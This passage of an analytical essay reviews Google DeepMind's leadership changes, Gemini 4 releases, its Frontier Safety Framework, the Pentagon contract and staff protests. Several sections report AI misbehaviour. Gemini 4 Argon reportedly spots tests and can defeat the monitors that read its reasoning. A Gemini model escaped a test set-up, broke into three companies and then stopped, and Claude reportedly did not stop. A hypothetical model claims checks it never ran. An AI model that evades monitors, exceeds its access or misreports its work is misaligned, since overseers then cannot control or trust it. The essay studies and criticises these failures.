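In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Randolph gives good reasons to doubt that Google sacrificed science to sell chatbots. A spokesperson told her that many of the moves were more than a year old, and AlphaFold's public database and prediction server are still running. John Moult, who co-founded the contest in which AlphaFold proved itself, was not surprised that DeepMind had moved on. The company had chosen a problem with a clear test of success, and it had succeeded. Biologists still can't reliably predict how a protein switches between shapes, but many groups outside DeepMind now work on such questions.

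The AlphaFold researchers' next jobs are better evidence of competitive pressure than their team's breakup, since a team can reasonably break up once its work is finished. Google assigned Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to a "Code Strike" team it had assembled to improve its models' programming, where it lagged behind OpenAI and Anthropic. His colleague Jonas Adler joined the team too. In June 2026 Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, and Adler and another AlphaFold veteran, Alexander Pritzel, were due to join him there.

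The laboratory has also changed how it chooses research. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its science team, told the Financial Times that for nine years it had focused on "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal, and that "the strategy has evolved". It now also builds systems on top of Gemini to help scientists with many kinds of work and eventually automate some of it.

Building scientific assistants on Gemini may be better for science. A general assistant that saves each of a million researchers an hour a week could easily be worth more than another specialised program. But this approach weakens Hassabis's argument that people could have had the benefits of specialised systems while AGI was delayed. Improving these assistants depends on improving Gemini, so the search for cures and progress toward AGI increasingly rely on the same model. That would make it harder for a government to slow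 one without slowing the other.

### The summer of 2026

Google's lead after Gemini 3 lasted only a few months. Engineers who spoke anonymously to Nolan said the trouble began in the summer of 2025, when Google was concentrating on its search traffic and on beating ChatGPT at conversation, while its rivals were working on programming and agents. Those abilities turned out to matter well beyond software companies, because an agent that can write code can also organise files or prepare a report.

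In May 2026 Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it in June, but it wasn't ready. In late June engineers added more programming examples to its training data, which helped less than they had hoped, and by mid-July Google was reportedly restarting training. Business Today's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* attributes this account to Bloomberg and adds that Alphabet's shares fell about 4% on 16 July.

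The delay shows that Google can publicly hold back a flagship model for months, even when its share price falls as a result. The reported reason was that the model wasn't good enough at programming. Nobody has reported that safety testers asked for the extra time.

People were also leaving. In a single week in June, Google lost Jumper and Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, who went to OpenAI. The employees Nolan interviewed blamed the departures on generous offers from rivals about to go public, frustration at being behind, and exhaustion. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. A laboratory that is always catching up has little time for careful testing, which requires people to look into odd results that may turn out to be nothing.

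On 5 August, Hassabis handed the daily running of the laboratory to Kavukcuoglu. The same day, Dean announced that he was leaving to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer, who had led Gemini together, had all left within about two months.

Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company would let his team make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. DeepMind's founders had wanted similar freedom. But independence from shareholders doesn't by itself make a laboratory more cautious. Discovery Loop aims to automate the experiments researchers use to improve AI, with much less human involvement.

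### Four models in seven weeks

In August the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote Gemini off, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. But on 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and confirmed that it would never release Gemini 3.5 Pro. According to The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*, Google gave Argon first to selected cybersecurity partners and said it was taking part in the American government's voluntary process for examining models before release. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model was available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

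This was a staged release of the kind Hassabis recommends, but it gave defenders only a 13-day head start. If a hospital had learned through Argon that its records system had a serious flaw, the hospital's suppliers would have had less than two weeks to write, test and install a fix before everyone else could use the model.

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. With Hydrogen, a faster model for everyday tasks, that made four Gemini 4 models in roughly seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. The models succeeded commercially and technically. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* claims first place for Neon on an independent index of programming agents, the area where Gemini 3.5 Pro had failed.

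Google now releases more models within each generation of Gemini and replaces some of them quickly. This has changed more than the time between generations, which has shortened only slightly. The second generation came a year after the first, the third 11 months later, and the fourth between 10 and 11 months after that. Within a generation, Neon replaced Argon 36 days after Argon's general release. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu have both said that no company can test a model as well as millions of users can. Users had about five weeks to find Argon's faults, and Google then had to work out which of them also applied to Neon.

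The pace would also strain the standards body that Hassabis proposed. Four models in 49 days means a new one about every 16 days. If testers kept each for the full 30 days, they would usually have two of Google's models at once. If five laboratories released models at this rate, the number under test would average

5 × 30 ÷ 16 ≈ 9.

They could save time by testing only what had changed since the previous model. But they would need to know what those changes were, and the plan only encourages laboratories to publish technical details.

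### Gemini helps to build Gemini

Kavukcuoglu explained Google's recovery in a Financial Times interview on 30 November, four years after ChatGPT appeared. He partly credited recursive self-improvement for the faster progress. According to Mint, he also said that human oversight remained essential and that Google would never give it up entirely, for fear of losing control of a superintelligent system.

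He gave no figure for how much self-improvement had contributed. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) sensibly warns that the interview doesn't mean Gemini can develop the next Gemini by itself. For some sense of scale, in 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google agent that searches for better algorithms, sped up one calculation used in training Gemini by 23%. Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that this cut total training time by about 1%.

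The effect was small because the calculation takes up only part of the training. If it takes a share *f* of the total time and now runs 1.23 times as fast, the saving is

*f* × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19 × *f*,

so a saving of 1% means that *f* was only about 5%. Ten separate improvements of that size would make training about 10% shorter, which is useful but no explosion. Models that write most of an engineer's code and plan experiments could save far more. Outsiders can't tell how much, since Google hasn't published a measurement.

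Kavukcuoglu also told the newspaper that there had been no sudden change and that much of Gemini 4's improvement came from bets the laboratory had made six or seven months earlier. Those bets would date from around May, when Hassabis was still chief executive and Google was promising Gemini 3.5 Pro for June. If so, the August reorganisation did not cause Gemini's recovery, and the laboratory's next models were already going to be good when Hassabis handed it over.

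In his July essay, Hassabis had listed control of recursively self-improving systems among the problems on the horizon. By November, his successor was crediting an early form of self-improvement with helping Google compete. The two statements are compatible if engineers still check everything important, but checking gets harder as the method works better. If agents proposed 1,000 changes a day to the software that trains the next model, and an engineer could properly review 20 a day, Google would need 50 reviewers. If the next model proposed 10,000 a day, Google would need 500 reviewers or better tools. Otherwise it would have to let some changes through without a person reading them, and a rival that did so would move faster than a company that reviewed every change.

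Kavukcuoglu said in the same interview that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He evidently doesn't think this conflicts with oversight. But a promise never to give up oversight entirely doesn't settle how much Google would give up to stay at the frontier, and he didn't describe any check that Google would keep even if that meant losing its lead.

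### Why did Hassabis step aside?

Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and that he wanted the "time and space to focus on the big picture". He also wanted to do more at Isomorphic Labs. Pichai said they had long been discussing such a role and Hassabis was already spending much of his time on outside work.

Journalists mostly looked to Google's difficulties to explain the announcement. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) discussed the announcement alongside delayed models, departing researchers, pressure from rivals and employees' anger over an agreement with the Pentagon. Exame (2026) mentioned investors' fear that Google was falling behind. Engineers told Nolan that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time and power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. Some staff complained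 that Hassabis was rarely around, unlike Sergey Brin, who had come out of retirement to work on Gemini. Google denied that power was shifting, said that Hassabis was present in London and often visited California, and promised that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, described Hassabis as "elevated" and linked the change to the question of who will eventually succeed Pichai. Alphabet's chief scientist is arguably more senior than the head of one of its laboratories, although he manages far fewer people.

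Hassabis's explanation deserves some weight because his earlier actions were consistent with it. He spent months briefing governments on his standards body and published the essay three weeks before he stepped aside. Someone who expects AGI within a few years and thinks the rules for it are missing has good reason to work on those rules rather than argue about a programming benchmark.

Kavukcuoglu was also an odd choice of successor if Google was punishing someone for the delays, because he was at least as responsible for Gemini 3.5 Pro as Hassabis was. He was Google's chief AI architect and had already been helping to run Gemini. He joined DeepMind in 2012, before Google bought it, and helped to create DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games, so he isn't an outsider sent to control the laboratory.

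But a wish for more time doesn't explain why Google left the post of chief executive empty. Hassabis could have become chair and Kavukcuoglu chief executive of Google DeepMind. Instead, Pichai made Kavukcuoglu a senior vice president who reports to Pichai. This fits the engineers' view that Google was drawing the laboratory closer, which one of them called a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Hassabis probably did want to leave the daily work, and Google probably took the opportunity to tighten its control. The second claim is based on a few anonymous employees' accounts and an organisation chart, so it could be wrong.

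### What an adviser can do

Hassabis lost the power to make the first decision about Gemini. He never had final authority over it, because even as chief executive he answered to Pichai. Suppose testers find, two days before a release, that a new Gemini model sometimes claims to have run checks it hasn't run. In July Hassabis could have told the team to wait, and Pichai would have had to overrule a Nobel laureate to release the model on time. In September the release would have gone ahead unless Hassabis persuaded Kavukcuoglu or Pichai to stop it.

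The same applies to his standards body, because he can no longer volunteer Gemini for testing on his own authority. In June, he could describe a rule to a minister and start following it the next day. Now the minister would have to ask Kavukcuoglu or Pichai whether Google will follow it.

But Google's support for testing doesn't depend only on him. The company published its own version of the proposal before his essay appeared, and it took part in the government's process for Argon eight weeks after he stepped aside. Kavukcuoglu may share his views on testing, having worked with him for over 13 years.

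Hassabis's new role also frees him from having to ship a model each month, so he can spend a week with European officials without neglecting Gemini, and he can criticise the race without having to lead Google's part in it. It is doubtful that this makes him more independent, because he remains an Alphabet executive, and Pichai, in announcing the role, called his work on AGI "vitally important to Alphabet and humanity". If Hassabis comes to believe that a model is good for Alphabet and bad for humanity, he can tell Pichai, but Pichai will decide whether Google releases it.

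## Has Google kept its commitments on safety, openness and weapons?

Hassabis can now only advise on a release, so Google's day-to-day restraints are mostly its own written promises. It has promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, report the results and share its research, and until 2025 it also promised not to build AI for weapons. It has kept some of these promises and rewritten others, usually when they had become burdensome or rivals had not made similar ones.

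### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a set of rules for finding out whether a model could contribute to a disaster and deciding what to do if it could. Its central idea is the critical capability level. To set one, Google's researchers imagine how a model might lead to severe harm and then work out the minimum capabilities it would need. A model below that level shouldn't be able to contribute much to that kind of harm, even without safeguards.

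The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has five of these levels. A model reaches the first if it gives people with modest resources enough help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. A similar level covers cyberattacks, and an exploratory one covers manipulating people's beliefs and behaviour. The other two concern AI research. A model reaches the lower one when Google has used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the higher one when it could replace any Google team that works on improving AI at about the same cost.

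Google doesn't give a number of deaths or dollars for "severe". Anthropic's draft bill set figures for both, so a more specific definition is possible.

Google tests a new frontier model against the critical levels before its first release outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as giving it to a few trusted testers. Its staff try to give the model the tools and computing time that an attacker might give it, because a model can look safer on its own than inside a well-designed agent. They also set an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level to give Google time to prepare.

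Suppose the cyber test has 50 problems, and Google's experts think a model that solves 40 could seriously help an attacker. Suppose also that new models solve about five more problems each month, and Google repeats the full test every two months. An alert threshold of 30 is just low enough, because if a model solves 29 in one test, its successor should solve no more than 39 in the next. If progress doubles to ten problems a month, the successor could solve 49 before the next test. The framework lets Google test more often or move the threshold when models improve faster.

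If a model reaches a critical level, engineers add safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it and verifying who they are. They then test the safeguards by attacking them. They also write a safety case, an argument, which others can assess, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google also recommends a level of security for the model's weights, because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards.

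The final decision belongs to "the appropriate governance function", which Google doesn't identify. Version 2.0 gave examples, including the AGI Safety Council that Legg leads, all of them bodies inside Google. No outsider has to agree before Google releases a model. If a model poses a serious risk to public safety that Google hasn't dealt with, the company "aims" to share information with governments.

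The rules are also much looser for work inside the company. For the levels on weapons, hacking and manipulation, Google needs adequate safeguards only before releasing a model to outsiders, and may keep using and improving it internally without them. For the AI research levels, it also needs them before high-risk internal uses, such as having the model automate research. The only condition on further training is that the weights are secure enough, which Google judges for itself, so a laboratory could follow these rules fully and never have to pause.

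### When safeguards depend on rivals

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | a procedure for safeguards against misuse, and an approach to models that only pretend to share their makers' goals |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | a level for harmful manipulation, and more detail on how Google decides that a risk is acceptable |
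| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe, stronger security, and a section on governance |

AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists the original four areas. The later versions are mostly stricter and more detailed. In an outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk (2026) considers the latest version an improvement, particularly for its tracked levels and stronger security. But the reviewer calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on Google's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

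Google's framework still lets it consider what other developers do when it decides how strong its own protections should be. In version 2.0, Google wrote that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Version 3.1 drops that sentence but includes the condition in its detailed rules. When Google decides whether a model's safeguards against misuse are good enough, it may take into account what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If a rival's model is equally dangerous and has few safeguards, Google can conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models. Google recommends very strong security for a model that could automate its own researchers' work, but emphasises that the whole field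 has to adopt such security.

This reasoning is sometimes right. Suppose a rival's public model blocks only 10% of requests for help with a cyberattack, so an attacker succeeds 90% of the time. Google then releases an equally capable model that blocks 80%. An attacker who tries both fails only if both block him, which happens 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.8). Google's release therefore raises his chance of success only from 90% to 92%, so by withholding the model Google would lose customers and protect almost nobody.

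The trouble is that every developer can reason this way, so the least careful one sets the standard for the others. It also gives the wrong answer when everybody's safeguards are fairly good. If three models each block 90% of attempts, independently of each other, an attacker who tries all three succeeds

1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27%

of the time, compared with 10% if there were only one model. The third model adds about eight percentage points, nearly as much as the first. An assessment that compared it with the others and found it no worse would miss most of that.

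Google does not apply the comparison with rivals everywhere. Models that reach the AI research levels must have adequate safeguards whatever rivals have released, although the security of their weights may still depend on what others do. A company that says it will do something if others do is also more candid than one that promises it unconditionally and then drops the promise. But this condition makes the framework weakest in a race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

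In a post on version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that choosing the right thresholds on the way to AGI would require input from "broader society, including governments". Fourteen months later the company revised its thresholds again but, according to frontierrisk, issued no press release. It did add an explanation of the tracked levels to its existing post on version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Neither the framework nor that post describes any way for the public to take part.

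### Gemini 4 Argon

Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, is a good test of the framework because it was the first model to seriously challenge its thresholds. Google had reported that its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to the model card quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google could not be as sure that Argon was below the critical level.

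In the executive summary of its 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google says it "cannot rule out" that the model would approach three thresholds without safeguards. Two are the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The third is a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight so well that it might seriously undermine human control. The newsletter thezvi reproduces the summary in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*.

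Google's response largely followed the framework. Engineers added classifiers to detect dangerous requests and monitors to track the model's reasoning and actions. Internal and external red teams attacked the safeguards, and outside testers examined the model's abilities in biology, hacking and manipulation. Google first gave vetted cyber defenders a version of Argon without the usual restrictions on hacking, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). That makes sense, because a defender looking for holes in a hospital's software needs the abilities that Google wants to keep from attackers. Argon went on general release on 13 October, and the company published the safety report the same day, along with an introduction to its approach by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

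The available evidence suggests that Google kept its promise to test Argon and act on the results, but it reported those results in vague terms. If Google can't rule out that a model is "approaching" a critical level, the model may have passed that level or may still be some distance below it. Treating the uncertain case as dangerous is cautious, but the framework requires a safety case only when a model has reached a critical level, so the wording can leave it unclear which rules apply.

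The stealth result also means Google can no longer rely on an earlier safety argument for Argon. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because that would take both stealth and situational awareness, and it did badly on tests of both. The argument was strong because it didn't depend on knowing the model's aims. Google now has to show that Argon isn't inclined to deceive its operators, or that the monitors would catch it. According to thezvi, Argon recognizes that it is being tested much more often than earlier models did, and it can often defeat the monitors that read its reasoning when it has a motive to, though it then does worse on hard tasks. Google says it avoids training the model against those monitors, which would teach it to hide its reasoning better.

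Google's report also concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated its AI research from end to end, although some parts of the work are becoming automated with people still involved. Seven weeks later, Kavukcuoglu partly credited recursive self-improvement for the laboratory's faster progress. Both statements can be true, because the critical level refers to "substantially" faster progress, and he may have been thinking of a small gain or of models later than Argon. But "substantially" isn't defined by a number, so if a generation of Gemini takes ten months instead of 12, Google can decide whether that counts. If it does, the framework calls for stronger security and for a safety case before Google releases the model or uses it to automate research.

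Google also decides how much of this to repeat for the next model. It treats versions built mainly from the same foundational training run as one model, and gives a later version the full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable in a way that might undermine the earlier conclusion. This is reasonable for small changes, but Google announced four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, so how thoroughly they were tested depended heavily on Google judging correctly which changes were small. In early November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's dated list of safety summaries, listed a card for Argon but no separate one for Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had announced on 28 October. Google may have considered Argon's card sufficient, or Carbon may not yet have been widely available.

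### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Argon was much better documented than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google launched on 25 March 2025 as its most capable model. Fortune (2025) reported that two weeks later Google had still not published a model card, which describes a model's limits and safety tests. Google and other companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report on every significant new public model, including tests of dangerous abilities. They had also promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about how they carried out their safety frameworks.

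Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 models were generally available, and a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon". The technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, 12 weeks after the launch.

Google said that the first release was experimental and that it would publish one full report for each family of models. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, called the card meager. He wrote on X that reporting once per family might leave out versions Google had adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original model, as Fortune reported. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind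 of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

The dispute over the Seoul commitments is hard to settle because they set no deadline for publication and let a company withhold information that would increase risks or reveal too many commercial secrets. A company could publish a year late and claim to have complied. The White House promise was clearer, and "experimental" is a poor excuse for delaying a report on a model that the public could already use. A drug company that sold pills in pharmacies would be expected to publish their side effects even if it called the pills experimental. Google kept the White House promise late, so people who used the model in its first three weeks did so without the report.

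Google has improved since. It published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in the same month as the model, and Argon's report came out on the day of general release. It is still less clear what outsiders did in the tests. Reviewing Gemini 3, thezvi complained that Google did not name its external testers, so readers could not ask them whether they agreed with the company's summary. A named tester could at least confirm the basic facts on the day of release and publish the details later.

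### Who gets to read the research?

Google's 2018 AI principles included a promise to share AI knowledge, partly by publishing research. The promise was loose, but scientists had good reason to take it seriously, because Google had published the transformer and DeepMind later released AlphaFold with its method and predictions.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, after interviewing seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it much harder to publish research. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. The newspaper said the company was most reluctant to release work that rivals could exploit or that made Gemini look worse than competing models. Google replied that its teams could still publish, and it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

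When DeepMind was deciding whether to publish its Chinchilla research, the argument for secrecy was that careless firms might misuse it. The same argument could justify some of the later restrictions. If Google finds a way to train a model with half the computing power, keeping the method secret for six months denies it to both competitors and careless firms, and outsiders can't tell which Google had in mind.

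A paper that makes Gemini look bad is different. If a researcher finds that Gemini gives dangerous answers more often than a rival's model, holding back the result protects Google's sales without making anyone safer. Publishing it could help customers choose the safer model and would give the team that builds Gemini a stronger reason to fix the problem. If the newspaper's sources are right about this restriction, it is very hard to reconcile with the scientific method as Hassabis describes it, which depends on people trying to prove each other wrong. But the sources were anonymous, and Google does publish research that reflects badly on AI in general, including tests of whether its own models can deceive.

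AlphaFold became less open. In May 2024, DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without its code. The model predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, such as drugs. Scientists could use it only through a server that limited how many predictions they could run and what they could study. Hundreds of them signed a letter protesting that they could not check or build on the work. DeepMind released the code that November, but only for academic use. Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's drug-discovery company, had a commercial interest in keeping commercial use to itself.

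Google's promise to share research had no details, so it is fairer to say that Google changed its practice than that it broke the promise. It publishes more than most companies in its position, but it used to share an unusual amount and has become more like its competitors.

### The promise about weapons

Google's pledge on weapons was far more definite. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's AI analysed drone footage, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose or use was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would continue to work with armed forces in other areas, such as training and cybersecurity.

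Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, the day it published version 2.0 of the safety framework. Hassabis and Manyika defended the new principles in a joint blog post. They wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports, and that democracies should lead it. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that would protect people and support national security. Under the revised principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights but no longer names anything it will refuse to build. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

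There is a reasonable argument for the change. If China's army has excellent AI and America's does not, a pledge that keeps good engineers away from American defence could make a war more likely or its outcome worse. Soldiers defending a democracy may also need help that involves hurting people. But this argument only concerns weapons, and Google also dropped its pledge on surveillance. That pledge covered only surveillance that violated accepted norms, so Google could have kept it and still helped democracies defend themselves.

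Google was entitled to revise its own principles, and it did so in public. But a pledge is useful mainly when it is hard to keep, and a competitor's progress was the kind of pressure that employees in 2018 had wanted the pledge to withstand. Google's promise about what it would never do lasted less than seven years. DeepMind's founders had also sought a ban on military use when they sold the company.

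### The Pentagon contract

In April 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract says Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control. Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* quotes Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who later resigned, as saying that Google also seems to have little visibility into how the Pentagon uses its AI.

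The word "appropriate" makes a large difference. Suppose an analyst has a model propose 300 targets, and an officer has to approve or reject them all within an hour. A person is overseeing the system, but nobody could check the evidence for a building in the 12 seconds available for each target. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, describes this danger in the same article. Google might consider this oversight inadequate, but the contract gives it no power to stop the officer, and on a secret network it might never find out. Under the 2018 pledge, Google would have had a clear reason to refuse this use from the start.

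No published reporting shows that Gemini has selected targets. Much of what the Pentagon wants is probably ordinary office work, which the old pledge allowed. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* reports that Google says it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles. Outsiders can't judge how well a review works when the full contract and the way the model is used are secret.

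Refusing would also have been costly. The contract was worth up to $200 million, which is little for a company of Google's size. Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google's Pentagon Partnership* (2026) reports that after Anthropic refused a deal on these terms, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and told military agencies and defence contractors to stop using its products. Google sells cloud computing to many such contractors, so it could have lost much more than $200 million. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements.

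The contract doesn't clearly violate Google's current principles, which are broad enough to permit it. People therefore dispute whether Google has kept its promise of human oversight and respect for human rights, and they will probably continue to, because the evidence is classified.

### The staff who objected

Employees have been the most persistent critics of Google's military work. In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts and set up a new governance body, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. They were particularly concerned about Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. In February 2026, staff demonstrated outside the London office, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind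 Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

On 27 April 2026, hours before Google signed the classified agreement, employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse it. They argued that nobody could check for abuses on a classified network, so the only safe course was to reject all classified work. News Ghana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access* reported more than 560 signatures, and later reports gave more than 600. About two-fifths of the signatories, or roughly 240, came from Google DeepMind, so reports that 600 DeepMind employees signed are mistaken.

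The 2018 petition succeeded partly because it had nearly seven times as many signatures, when Google was roughly half the size. It also helped that Google had little government business to lose then, and that people could hardly have accused it of falling behind in a race for AI leadership.

Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* reports that staff in London voted in April to seek recognition for two unions. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that there had been no vote to unionise at that stage. Both accounts may be accurate, since only union members appear to have voted. The workers wanted Google to restore the 2018 pledge, let people refuse projects on moral grounds and create an independent ethics body. DeepMind's founders had tried to obtain a similar body, but with seats for themselves.

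Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned in June and wrote in July that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign the agreement, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. If he is right, Google broke an assurance to its staff as well as withdrawing a public one, but his is the only account. Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October. Liguori told the BBC that people were afraid of retaliation. Google says it prohibits retaliation and has channels for ethical concerns.

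These resignations also affect safety. A company that relies on internal review needs reviewers who are willing to object, and those people are among the most likely to leave over a decision they think is wrong. The colleagues who stay may be just as principled, but they have seen that 600 signatures did not delay the contract.

### An accident in May

In May 2026 the Israeli company Irregular was testing a Gemini model's hacking abilities when a mistake in its set-up gave the model access to the internet. The model got into the systems of three real companies. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it.

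Google said it had seen no need for a public announcement because the model stopped by itself each time it identified the systems as real, the companies came to no harm, and the model had not acted against its training, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google had told the affected companies, and a spokesperson said it had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google also worked with Irregular to change the tests.

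In Google's favour, the people most directly affected knew, the testing firm made the mistake, and Gemini stopped, which is much better than carrying on. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude did not stop in a similar test when it detected that it was accessing real companies. Google also hadn't clearly promised to publish such incidents. The framework's clause on telling governments applies only when a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that Google hasn't dealt with.

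The timing is harder to defend. Irregular told the laboratories about the problem in late July, and Anthropic published an account of its own incidents on 30 July. Google had a rival's example to follow but said nothing for about seven weeks, while governments were deciding how to regulate AI. A legislator who read in August about the other laboratories' accidents could reasonably have concluded that Google's tests were safer, even though they had used the same outside firm and had the same problem.

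Harm is also a poor criterion for deciding what to publish. Airlines report near misses because investigators can learn as much from a plane that almost crashed as from one that did, with far less harm. Suppose a dozen tests go wrong, and the models stop themselves in 11 but damage a hospital in the twelfth. If companies announce only the twelfth, outsiders will see a single freak accident and won't know that 11 other tests went wrong. They also won't learn that models usually stop themselves, which would have been useful evidence for Google.

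Hassabis still ran Google DeepMind in late July, though it isn't publicly known whether he had heard about the incident. In October he called such breaches "early warning shots". By then it was public that one of the models was Google's, but only because a newspaper had found out. Google broke no explicit promise, but it fell short of the scientific standard Hassabis recommends, which is to report awkward results without waiting for someone else to discover them.

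### Compared with other laboratories

Google's record compares better with its competitors' records than with Hassabis's ideals. It was the third frontier developer to adopt a safety framework, according to frontierrisk, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted 12 developers with one. Independent experts grade AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. They gave Google DeepMind a C in December 2025, up from a C− that summer. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, the highest grade, while Meta, xAI and the Chinese laboratories received a D or lower.

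The institute's notes give some idea of why Google trailed. In the summer edition, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what each company had published on its tests for biological and chemical dangers. Anthropic had reported more than ten evaluations of Claude 4 Opus in great detail, including a trial of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro was moderately detailed, and DeepSeek had published nothing. A 217-page report on Argon would presumably have earned Google a higher mark.

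The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so its grades reflect strict standards that not everyone shares. But it applies the same standards to all the companies, so their ranking is more informative than the grades themselves. The grades came before the Pentagon contract and the accident in May. On those two matters Google compares unfavourably with Anthropic, which refused the contract and announced its own accidents, but better with OpenAI, whose agents did far more damage.

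## Would Hassabis and Legg slow down, and on what conditions?

Google's safety framework never requires the company to stop training a model, but Hassabis has said several times that he would support a pause or a slowdown, and Legg has cautiously welcomed the idea. Their conditions matter more than their support, because almost anyone would agree to slow down if all their competitors did too.

### The hunger strike

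On 5 September 2025 Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. He was a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher from France, according to The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development Outside Google DeepMind*. Guido Reichstadter had started one outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco four days earlier, and The SF Standard (2025) reported that he wanted the company to stop its "reckless actions" immediately. Trazzi made a much milder demand in a statement reposted by Remmelt (2025) in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, calling on Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same.

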